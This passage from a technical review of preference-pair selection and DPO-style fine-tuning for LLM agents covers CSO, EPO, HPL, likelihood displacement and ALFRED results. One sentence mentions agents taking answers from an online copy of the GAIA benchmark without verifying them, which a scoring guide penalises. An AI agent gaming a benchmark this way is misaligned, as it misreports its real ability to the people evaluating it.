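Requiring a minimum gap between scores removes the pairs whose order is least certain. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developers have no prior idea how far apart the candidates' true scores are. The chance that two candidates are in the wrong order is then about 43% for a gap of 0.05, 14% for a gap of 0.30 and 0.2% for a gap of 0.80. But a minimum gap doesn't remove wrongly ordered pairs whose scores are far apart. If the reward model gave the apple 0.95 and the tomato 0.10, the inverted pair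 would pass almost any threshold.

Some developers make the threshold depend on the quality of the better candidate. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that read text from documents, starts with all ten pairs of five responses. If the better response scored at least 900 points, the gap had to be at least 200. If it scored between 800 and 900, the gap had to be at least 400. *Ada-RS* (2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a probability of keeping each pair:

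$$p_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{rs}}\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two scores, Δ_max is the largest gap for that prompt, and β_rs sets how strict the selection is. With β_rs at 0.5, the selection always keeps the example's pair with the largest gap, and keeps the apple and tomato pair 37% of the time and the tomato and mug pair 22% of the time.

### How the schemes compare in experiments

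Most tests of these schemes use chatbots rather than agents. An early warning against relying on the top score came from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. Developers often sampled many answers and trained only on the best, a practice they called rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues argue that this trusts the reward model too much. They use the term in its older statistical sense, in which each candidate is accepted with a probability that depends on its score *r* and the highest remaining score:

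$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

With β at 0.5, the four subgoals would have acceptance probabilities of 100%, 55%, 50% and 20%. With β at 0.05, the tomato's probability would fall to about 0.2%. Choosing a small β therefore means trusting the reward model a lot, and always taking the top candidate is the extreme case. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt, reduced them to eight, and used a ranking model to label pairs of these. The model agreed with people's preferences about 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant answers, which gives an idea of how many labels might be wrong.

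Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, compared several ways of choosing pairs. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and considered all 120 pairs. They kept a pair if the gap between its scores, divided by a temperature and put through the logistic function, was above a threshold. On two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4, this method did better than pairing the best answer with the worst, which did better than pairing the best answer with a random one. On one benchmark, the model trained on best-and-random pairs did worse than the SFT model it started from.

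That result is relevant to EPO because a pair drawn at random from EPO's data matches the best answer with a random one. Khaki and colleagues suggest that the random answer is sometimes nearly as good as the chosen one, which makes the comparison noisy. This may matter less for subgoals, where usually only one answer is right. The minimum-gap scheme also produced more pairs than the others, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data.

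Pairing the best answer with the worst was already in use for training reward models. *West-of-N* (2024) reports that adding such pairs improved a reward model about as much as adding human feedback. But sampling more answers does not necessarily improve the results. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that the trained chatbots mostly stopped improving or got worse.

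They then tested 21 ways to choose a pair from the 200 answers, using the highest score, the lowest score, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. Choosing an answer two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one two below usually worked best. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on these pairs won 48.2% of comparisons with a reference model, after correcting for answer length. Pairing the highest score with the lowest reduced the win rate by about three points. When the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above, the win rate was only 34.6%.

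The extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so easy to recognise that the model learns little from rejecting it. In practice, they recommend pairing the best of all samples with the worst of five random ones. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position of the rejected answer may not be critical.

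Experiments with image generators also favour wide gaps. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training on all six pairs of four images with training on only the widest or only the narrowest gap. Training on the widest gap worked best, followed by all six pairs and then the narrowest gap.

However, a small gap in scores can mean that a comparison is difficult rather than noisy. In a later stage of training, Mohsin and colleagues deliberately included pairs with small gaps, often a flawed solution and its repaired version. This stage raised one model's accuracy on a set of math problems from 66.1% to 69.8%. The specific improvement in the repaired version is a reason to trust the order even when the scores are close, and that reason is missing when the two candidates are unrelated.

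The number of candidates also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses data in which a perfect judge picks the best of *N* samples. A larger *N* makes the difference within each pair clearer, but it concentrates the comparisons on the top candidates and leaves out those in the middle. If each comparison is drawn as a line between two candidates, the diagram approaches a star with the best candidate at its centre. EPO's pairs for one prompt form this star, since every pair includes the apple and none compares the tomato with the mug.

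In one test by Pukdee and colleagues, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with *N* = 16 candidate answers per prompt was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with *N* = 2. The smaller dataset needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated answers. The researchers therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are hard to obtain and a small *N* when they are easy to obtain. EPO's labels are easy to obtain once the reward model exists, which would favour few candidates for each of many prompts, although these results concern training reward models rather than policies.

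*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a small example with policies that write sonnets. Training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain over SFT, while training on 65 pairs brought a very slight one. The data are too few to be conclusive, but five pairs from one prompt are clearly less useful than five pairs from different prompts.

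### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose two candidates both have a true score of 0.6, and the reward model independently gives each either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.8 in three cases out of four, so its average is 0.7. Picking the highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to select one that the model has overrated.

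Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out, it affects any choice of the best-looking option, including the choice of a medical treatment from trial results. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the average overestimate when one evaluator scores *N* candidates. If the qualities and errors follow normal distributions, it is

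$$\sigma_e\,\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_N$$

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and *m_N* is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. If σ_e is 0.2 and λ is one half, the top score is too high by about 0.15 with four candidates, 0.25 with 16 and 0.35 with 100.

Despite this overestimate, the top candidate is still the best guess if the reward model is equally unreliable about all the candidates. But if its scores are noisier for some candidates, those will reach the top more often than they should. In EPO, the candidates with noisier scores are likely to be unusual answers of a kind missing from the reward model's training data.

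The overestimate also makes minimum gaps less reliable. The lowest score tends to be too low for the same reason that the highest tends to be too high, so the gap between them is exaggerated. If four candidates are equally good and σ_e is 0.2, the average gap between the best and worst scores is about 0.41. With a minimum gap of 0.4, about half of such prompts would still produce a pair, with no real difference to learn. With 16 equally good candidates, the average gap would be about 0.71, so developers who sample more candidates need a higher threshold.

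A threshold on a single score has a similar problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by *e*, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also *e*. If developers accept the change only when it measures as an improvement, the average error among accepted changes is about 1.53*e*, so the harmful change appears to improve the system by about half of *e*. To correct such mistakes, developers need new evidence whose errors are unrelated to those of the original score, such as the results of running the candidate.

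### Critical Step Optimization

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, use scores only to decide what is worth running. Their method, CSO, keeps a pair only if the chosen action then leads to a completed task. They applied it to CK-Pro-8B, an agent with 8 billion parameters that browses the web, reads files and uses other tools. Each round has six steps:

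1. The policy attempts the training tasks, and the developers keep only the failed trajectories.
2. At each step of a failed trajectory, a stronger expert model proposes five alternative actions.
3. A scorer rates the policy's original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate for training if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
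4. For each alternative above 0.65, the developers return to that step, substitute the alternative for the original action, and let the policy continue to the end of the task.
5. If the final answer is correct, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the original becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the developers discard the alternative.
6. They fine-tune the policy on these pairs with DPO, then collect new failures for the next round.

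The two thresholds guarantee a gap of more than 0.20 and require one action to be fairly good and the other fairly poor. The policy continues after the alternative because an action is of little use to the policy if only the expert can finish the task from there. In a web search, for example, the expert might propose a query that returns a long technical document. If the policy can't find the answer there, the pair is not included.

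Li and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model prompted with a scoring guide, as the scorer, whereas EPO trains a reward model. The guide gives the most weight to correct code (35%) and relevance to the task (25%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the expert, so it might favour its own proposals when scoring, which is another reason to run them.

Li and colleagues tested the trained agent on the 103 text-only questions in GAIA and the 100 difficult search tasks in XBench-DeepSearch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

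| Agent | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| CK-Pro-8B after SFT | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| + SFT on its own successes | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| + ETO (pairs of whole trajectories) | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| + DPO on scored steps, without running them | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| + IPR (steps compared by rollouts) | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| + CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 41.0 |

CSO's score of 49.5% on 103 questions is about 51 correct answers, compared with 37 after SFT and 46 with IPR. The improvement over SFT is substantial, but the lead over IPR is only about five questions on each benchmark. Although Li and colleagues averaged three runs, a different set of questions could easily change the size of that lead.

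### What the scores and the checks contribute

Li and colleagues also trained versions of the agent without the scoring step or without the check.

| Selection of pairs | GAIA | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and checking | 49.5% | 671 |
| Checking alone | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Scoring alone | 43.6% | 4,126 |

Using the scores and the check together produced about six more correct answers than the scores alone, with a sixth of the pairs. It produced about one more than the check alone, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement in quality. The scorer mainly helps by reducing the number of alternatives the policy has to run.

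Scoring alone still gave about eight more correct answers than SFT, so the unchecked pairs were useful on the whole. Only about one in six passed the check, but a pair that failed could still be in the right order, because the policy can take a better alternative action and then fail through a later mistake.

The check can also accept a pair it should reject. Suppose the original attempt failed, and the policy has a 30% chance of finishing the task from a certain step, whichever action it takes there. If all five alternatives score above 0.65 and the policy runs each once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. CSO would then record a preference between equally good actions. Running the original action several more times would reveal some of these cases, but CSO does not do this.

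Scores can catch some problems that a check on the final answer would miss. For example, the scoring guide tells the model to penalise actions that take answers from an online copy of the GAIA dataset without verifying them.

Li and colleagues varied several other settings:

- **Number of alternatives.** Three per step gave 46.6% on GAIA, while five and seven both gave 49.6%. On XBench the results were 26%, 29% and 28%.
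- **Thresholds.** With 0.50 and 0.60 in place of 0.45 and 0.65, the GAIA result was 48.5%, about one question lower. Li and colleagues call the new thresholds tighter and report slightly fewer candidate steps, but both changes should let more steps through, so this test is hard to interpret.
- **The expert.** On GAIA's 39 easiest questions, the agent scored 61.5% with Claude as the expert, 56.4% with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B and 53.8% with GPT-4.1. The SFT agent scored 46.2%.
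- **The scorer.** With GPT-4.1 as the scorer, CSO reached 53.3% on the easiest questions. When the scorer instead picked the best of the policy's five proposed actions at every step of the test, the agent reached 56.2% with Claude and 48.7% with GPT-4.1.

### Who supplies the chosen and rejected actions

CSO takes its chosen actions from the expert and its rejected ones from the policy. Li and colleagues compared this with two other combinations, using the same failed trajectories and critical steps.

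| Chosen action | Rejected action | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's success | Policy's failure | 49.5% |
| Expert's success | Expert's failure | 46.6% |
| Policy's success | Policy's failure | 42.7% |

The source of the chosen action seems to matter more than the source of the rejected one. Using the policy's successes instead of the expert's led to about seven fewer correct answers, while using the expert's failures instead of the policy's led to about three fewer. EPO is closest to the last row because its candidates come mainly from the policy. A policy that never proposes the right subgoal can't learn it from such pairs, however good the reward model is.

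In an apparently conflicting result, Khaki and colleagues found that pairing the model's own best and worst answers worked better than using the same number of pairs annotated by people or larger models. The difference may arise because CSO tests whether the policy can use an expert's action before training on it, while ordinary annotations get no such test.

### The cost of checking

Li and colleagues estimate that one round of CSO data takes about 168 million tokens. Pairs based on scores alone take about 141 million, and ETO, which needs complete expert trajectories, takes about 212 million. Checking adds about 19% to the tokens needed for score-only pairs. However, their breakdown of CSO's extra tokens includes the scoring and the additional runs but not the expert's five proposals at each step. It also counts a token from a proprietary model the same as one from the 8-billion-parameter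 policy, though their prices may differ greatly.

Checking also takes time, since the policy has to finish every task it restarts. The developers must be able to resume an attempt from an intermediate step, a feature Li and colleagues had to add to their agent software. They also need to know the correct final answer to each training task.

This last requirement makes CSO hard to apply to EPO's unannotated tasks, which have no reward for completion. In the tomato example, the success flag for picking up the apple would not reveal the mistake. The developers would need a test of the finished task that distinguishes the tomato from the apple.

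## Fine-tuning the agent on the preference pairs

With the pairs in hand, the developers can train the policy. EPO does this with DPO plus one extra term.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from an ordinary goal of reinforcement learning. The policy π should give answers with a high reward *r*(*x*, *y*), but it should stay close to a fixed reference model π_ref. In EPO, the reference model is the policy after SFT on the annotated tasks. The quantity to maximise is

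$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward model had scored that answer too high.

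This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the apple and the mug 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The apple's probability then rises to 73% if β is 1, and to 99.995% if β is 0.1.

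*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. However, solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, leaves a loss for a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*:

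$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The quantity *u*(*y*) is the answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. The log-ratio multiplied by β is called the implicit reward.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use a toy example with three possible answers to show what the last step of the derivation loses. The reference model gives the first two answers 50% each and the third nothing, and the only preference is for the first over the second. Reinforcement learning with the penalty would put all the probability on the first answer. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability is zero, even if most of the probability has gone to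 the third. This exact case can't occur in a real language model, which gives every answer at least a tiny probability, but the loss still doesn't include the probabilities of answers outside the pair.

### A lower loss with a less likely answer

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Here is an example with β at 0.1:

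| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −2.0 (13.5%) | −2.5 (8.2%) |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −3.0 (5.0%) | −6.0 (0.2%) |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.576 |

The chosen answer's log-ratio is −0.5 and the rejected answer's is −3.0. Their difference is 2.5, which multiplied by β gives 0.25, so the loss is −log σ(0.25) = 0.576. By this measure training has succeeded, although the policy now gives the right answer less often. The two answers together have lost ten percentage points of probability to unranked answers.

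The chosen answer's log-probability can rise by at most 2.0 here, because no probability exceeds 1, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls below its value at the start of training while the loss decreases. To find the cause, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

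They attribute this to the similarity of the two answers. A language model chooses its next token by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token. Training on a pair pushes the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. For "No" and "Never", the common part is presumably the negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

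For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score built from the model's internal vectors. If *H*⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and *H*⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 preference pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more training lowered the probability of the chosen answers, though at the lowest scores it raised that probability. The number of words that differed between the two answers in a pair did not predict the effect.

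When Razin and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse unsafe requests, displacement reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the training prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals.

Later studies report similar patterns. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.99% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through a summarisation dataset became even less likely in the second. With a modified loss, only 10.91% did. *ACPO* (2026) describes a milder case in models that read images. The implicit reward of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. Because the chosen answers' reward was still positive, they remained more likely than under the reference model, so this wouldn't count as displacement by Razin and colleagues'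 definition.

Many chatbots still improve with DPO, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless there. It does no harm when a good answer loses probability to another good answer. Displacement is riskier for plans. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several works, including one by Pang and colleagues from 2024, that found DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. An ALFRED subgoal usually has one correct answer out of hundreds, so most of the answers that could gain the lost probability are wrong.

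Because EPO uses a fixed answer format, both answers in a pair can begin with the same words, as in "Pick up object apple" and "Pick up object tomato". The probability of this shared opening appears in both log-ratios and cancels, so the DPO loss for this pair does nothing to keep the policy producing the opening. However, training on the last word changes weights that the opening also depends on.

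### EPO's extra term

Zhao and colleagues add a second term that trains the policy to reproduce the chosen answer token by token, as in SFT. In the notation used here, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

They describe DPO as "soft-alignment", because it only widens the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and say they also want to "hard-align" the policy to the top-ranked answer, the one most likely to be correct. Their other reasons are practical. The subgoal policy has to output both an action type and an object, or the rest of the agent can't use its answer, and they worried that DPO alone would be unstable with a large amount of machine-labelled data.

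In the example above, the new term rises from 2.0 to 2.5, so the change raises the total loss from 2.693 to 3.076 instead of lowering it. The shared opening now affects the loss too, because the new term covers every token of the chosen answer.

The extra term also has a much stronger effect than the DPO loss at the start of training. With β at 0.1, raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.1 initially lowers the DPO loss by about 0.005 and the extra term by 0.1, 20 times as much. With these settings, EPO is close to ordinary SFT on answers that a reward model picked, plus a fairly gentle push away from the rejected answers. Averaging the term over the tokens of the answer would reduce its weight somewhat.

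Razin and colleagues cite several earlier works that add such a term, including the one by Pang and colleagues. In their experiment on unsafe requests, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but training with DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked even better. This filter might not suit EPO well, because removing similar pairs could remove the comparisons the agent would learn the most from, such as apple against tomato.

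Yuan (2026) tracked this kind of loss more closely in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 pairs about company filings. The loss was a version of DPO that averages over tokens, plus an imitation term with a weight of 0.5. The likelihood of the chosen answers stayed almost flat, which is the purpose of the imitation term. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely.

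Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with strict output formats and averaged the results over eight training runs. Accuracy in extracting three fields from a text hardly changed (97.5% to 97.0%), and accuracy in writing calls to software tools fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. But when the model had to answer with one of five fixed labels, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Some errors were invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and others were valid labels that did not fit the question.

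The imitation term evidently does not protect formats that are missing from the training pairs. It's harder to say how much the term helped, because Yuan did no run without it. The result is fairly reassuring for EPO, because each of its two policies has only one kind of output and every chosen answer is an example of that kind.

### Copying the reward model's mistakes

An obvious objection to the extra term is that it trains the policy to imitate an answer that may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues introduce their loss partly because the reward model's labels are imperfect, yet the new term relies on those labels even more directly. If the tomato is correct but the reward model ranks the apple first, the term will train the policy to output "apple".

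A small calculation shows that plain DPO has the same problem. Suppose a group of prompts is so similar that the policy treats them alike, and the two possible answers, apple and tomato, each start at 50%. The reward model ranks the apple first for 80% of the prompts and the tomato first for the rest. The table shows the apple's probability after training to the lowest possible loss with β at 0.1.

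| Loss | Final probability of the apple |
|---|---|
| Imitation term alone | 80% |
| DPO alone | 99.9999% |
| Both | 83% |

The imitation term trains the agent to match the proportions in the labels. Under DPO, σ(β × the change in log-odds) must equal 0.8. With β = 0.1, this requires the log-odds to rise by 13.9, which multiplies the odds by about a million.

If the apple is correct throughout the group, every version answers correctly when the policy takes its most probable answer, so the 20% of mistaken labels do no harm. If the tomato is correct, the pairs cause every version to answer wrongly, and the extra term limits the damage by leaving the tomato a probability of 17%. Real training stops long before the minimum, so the figures will be less extreme, but I see no reason to expect the extra term to be the main cause of the errors in such cases.

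The objection is stronger when the correct answer is missing from the candidates. Suppose the correct object is the tomato, but the policy proposes only picking up the apple, picking up the mug and heating the apple. The DPO pairs then train the policy only to prefer picking up the apple over two other wrong answers, which does little harm. The extra term trains it to treat picking up the apple as correct, which takes probability away from the tomato. EPO is vulnerable to this because its candidates come mainly from a policy trained on few annotated examples.

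Consistent errors are also worse than scattered ones. If the detector regularly misses salt shakers, the wrong answer may be marked as preferred in most kitchens that have one, and the policy will learn to give that answer as a rule.

Zhao and colleagues found that EPO did better than SFT on the annotated tasks alone, so the copied mistakes did not outweigh the benefits. But they report no run with plain DPO, so the extra term's own contribution is unknown. A useful test would compare EPO with plain DPO and with SFT on the top-ranked answers, using the same pairs. Researchers could also apply the imitation term only to annotated tasks, where the answer is known to be right. That would still teach the format but do less to stop the chosen answers on other tasks from becoming less likely.

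### Whole trajectories, single steps and groups of steps

DPO works on any two pieces of text with the same prompt, so developers have to decide how much of the agent's attempt each pair should cover. EPO compares single subgoals or single actions. ETO compares whole trajectories, and IPR compares trajectories from a particular step onward.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ALFWorld that shows why the choice matters. The task is to put a cool mug in a cabinet. An agent trained with IPR searches the kitchen, finds a mug, takes it and puts it in a cabinet without cooling it. It then treats the task as finished and repeats useless commands until it runs out of steps.

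If the developers compare whole trajectories and reject the attempt with the warm mug, DPO pushes down every action in it equally, including finding the mug and picking it up. Actions that both attempts share from the beginning cancel, as the opening words of a subgoal do, but two independent attempts usually diverge early. With enough pairs, the errors average out because picking up the mug will appear in successes as well as failures. The final outcome is at least a reliable label for the attempt as a whole.

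Comparing steps that share a history limits the possible causes of failure to what happens after that history. But one step often changes the chance of success very little. An agent that carries the warm mug to the cabinet can still turn round and go to the fridge. If the two possible steps lead to success 90% and 80% of the time, it takes about 100 rollouts of each before the expected gap reaches two standard errors, and IPR uses five. Its loss also covers all the actions after the step, so a good step can still be penalized along with a later mistake.

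A group of steps is a compromise. "Go to the fridge, cool the mug" completes a recognisable part of the task, and a different pair of steps from the same point may leave the agent clearly worse off. If the success rates after the two groups were 95% and 75%, about 24 rollouts of each would be enough to tell them apart. Five would still be too few, but the larger gap makes the label less likely to be wrong.

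Each EPO subgoal covers a group of low-level actions, but the text in the pair contains only the subgoal's name. The reward model scores that text directly, so there is little doubt about which part deserves the credit. However, EPO doesn't compare sequences of subgoals. To handle an omission such as the uncooled mug, it depends on ALFRED's step-by-step descriptions mentioning the fridge.

### Hierarchical Preference Learning

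Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) (Gao et al., ICLR 2026) uses all three units at once. Training starts with SFT on successful trajectories from GPT-4o, which produces the agent used as the reference model. This agent then generates the rejected half of every pair, while the chosen half always comes from GPT-4o.

For the group pairs, Gao and colleagues cut each expert trajectory into groups and let the reference agent produce an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. They tried four ways of cutting:

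- three groups of equal length
- groups of three steps
- a cut wherever the agent is unusually uncertain about its next action (the top 20% of cases)
- a division into meaningful subtasks by GPT-4o.

Each group's reward is estimated from five rollouts that start where the group ends. Group length and the difference in reward between the expert's group and the agent's determine when a pair enters training. The first phase uses only short groups with a large difference. The second adds short groups with a medium difference and medium-length groups with a large one, and the third uses all the pairs. The total loss is the sum of an imitation term and three DPO losses, one for each unit. Unlike EPO's extra term, this imitation term uses expert trajectories, so it can't train the agent on a reward model's mistakes.

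The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over three training runs. InterCode-SQL is a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by querying a database. RFT is SFT with the agent's own successful attempts added to the training data. The last two columns give averages over the paper's six measures, including two success rates not shown in the table.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average, 7B | Average, 1.5B |
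|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 52.0 |
| RFT | 71.4 | 72.6 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 62.2 | 53.8 |
| ETO (trajectories) | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 | 55.4 |
| IPR (steps) | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 78.3 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| HPL, groups of three steps | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 56.7 |
| HPL, cuts at uncertainty | 83.1 | 83.3 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
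| HPL, cuts by GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 59.4 |

Most of the gain is in ALFWorld, where the best version of HPL beats IPR by 9.5 points in familiar rooms and 6.0 in new ones. In the other two environments, it leads by 1.0 and 1.5 points. This fits the argument about credit, because ALFWorld allows 30 turns per task and the others allow only 10.

It is less clear how much the method of division matters. With the larger model, GPT-4o's divisions scored only 0.4 points higher on average than uncertainty-based cuts, a difference within the variation between runs. The advantage was larger with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and two of the simpler versions did slightly worse than IPR on new ALFWorld tasks.

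HPL also has more training signals than ETO or IPR, since it uses pairs like theirs and adds its own. Gao and colleagues removed each DPO loss in turn, and removing the one for groups hurt performance most. In another test, they trained on all the group pairs from the beginning instead of in phases. The 7B model averaged 65.3, compared with 67.8 for the full method. More than half of HPL's lead over IPR may therefore come from training in phases, which developers could also try with other kinds of pairs.

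The group pairs take fewer language model calls to produce than the step pairs. For ALFWorld, the version with GPT-4o's divisions needed about 221,000 calls for its group pairs, while IPR's step pairs needed about 750,000 and ETO's trajectory pairs about 30,000. The full method uses all three sets, which take about a million calls in total. A version without the step pairs would avoid most of these calls.

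Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that groups make the loss less noisy but add a small bias, because a group leaves out whatever happens after it. The bias shrinks as groups get longer, but slowly when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a maximum reward of 1 and the paper's β of 0.3, their formula requires groups of 637 steps to keep the bias below 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, groups would still need 39 steps, which is longer than an entire ALFWorld attempt. Only the experiments, therefore, support using groups of about three steps.

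HPL would need further changes to work on EPO's unannotated tasks. These tasks would provide no expert groups to serve as the chosen half of each pair, and no final reward to estimate from rollouts. A reward model would have to score whole groups of steps, and its training data would need to include groups that leave out a necessary step, such as cooling the mug.

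## What the experiments in simulated households show

Zhao and colleagues tested their Llama 2 7B agent mainly in ALFRED, to see whether EPO can learn from unannotated tasks. They kept the annotations for 100%, 90% or 10% of the training set, and compared EPO with SFT on the annotated part alone. Both policies received the same kind of feedback as input, so the comparison isolates the effect of EPO's training.

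### Training with hidden annotations

Each agent attempted 821 validation tasks in new rooms and 820 in rooms from the training set. The table gives the percentage it completed.

| Training tasks with annotations | SFT, new rooms | EPO, new rooms | SFT, familiar rooms | EPO, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.83 | 54.81 | 49.39 | 50.24 |
| 90% | 52.86 | 54.45 | 48.41 | 49.88 |
| 10% | 46.89 | 50.91 | 43.05 | 46.68 |

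EPO did better than SFT in all six comparisons. In new rooms, it completed 8, 13 and 33 more tasks. The gain of 33, with 90% of the annotations hidden, matters most because the method is meant for cases where annotations are scarce. Hiding those annotations lowered SFT's score by 6.9 points, and EPO recovered 4.0 of them, or about 58%.

These differences are small for tests of this size. If the two agents had attempted separate samples of 821 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points. The gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points could easily be chance, and even 4.0 points would not be conclusive. The combined gain when the familiar rooms are included is better evidence, at 3.8 points with a standard error of about 1.7. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is probably somewhat smaller than these standard errors. However, Zhao and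 colleagues report only one result per setting, and another training run might produce a different gap.

The shortage was also fairly mild, since SFT with a tenth of the annotations still completed 87% as many tasks in new rooms as it did with all of them. ALFRED's machine-made demonstrations probably vary little, so a small sample may cover most of what the policy needs. A developer whose tasks vary more could gain more from EPO, but would also find the reward model harder to train.

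### What reading the feedback adds

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the feedback in the subgoal policy's prompt. They trained every version with SFT on all the annotations and used the same fixed program for the low-level actions.

| Feedback in the prompt | New rooms | Familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.97 | 40.36 |
| List of objects the agent has handled | 53.83 | 49.39 |
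| Image captions | 47.38 | 43.17 |
| Both | 53.34 | 50.36 |

The list alone raised success in new rooms by 9.9 points, or 81 tasks. EPO's training added only 8 tasks with the same annotations, and 33 when annotations were scarce. In new rooms, the list alone also led to four more completed tasks than the list with captions, so the combination Zhao and colleagues call the best is best only in familiar rooms.

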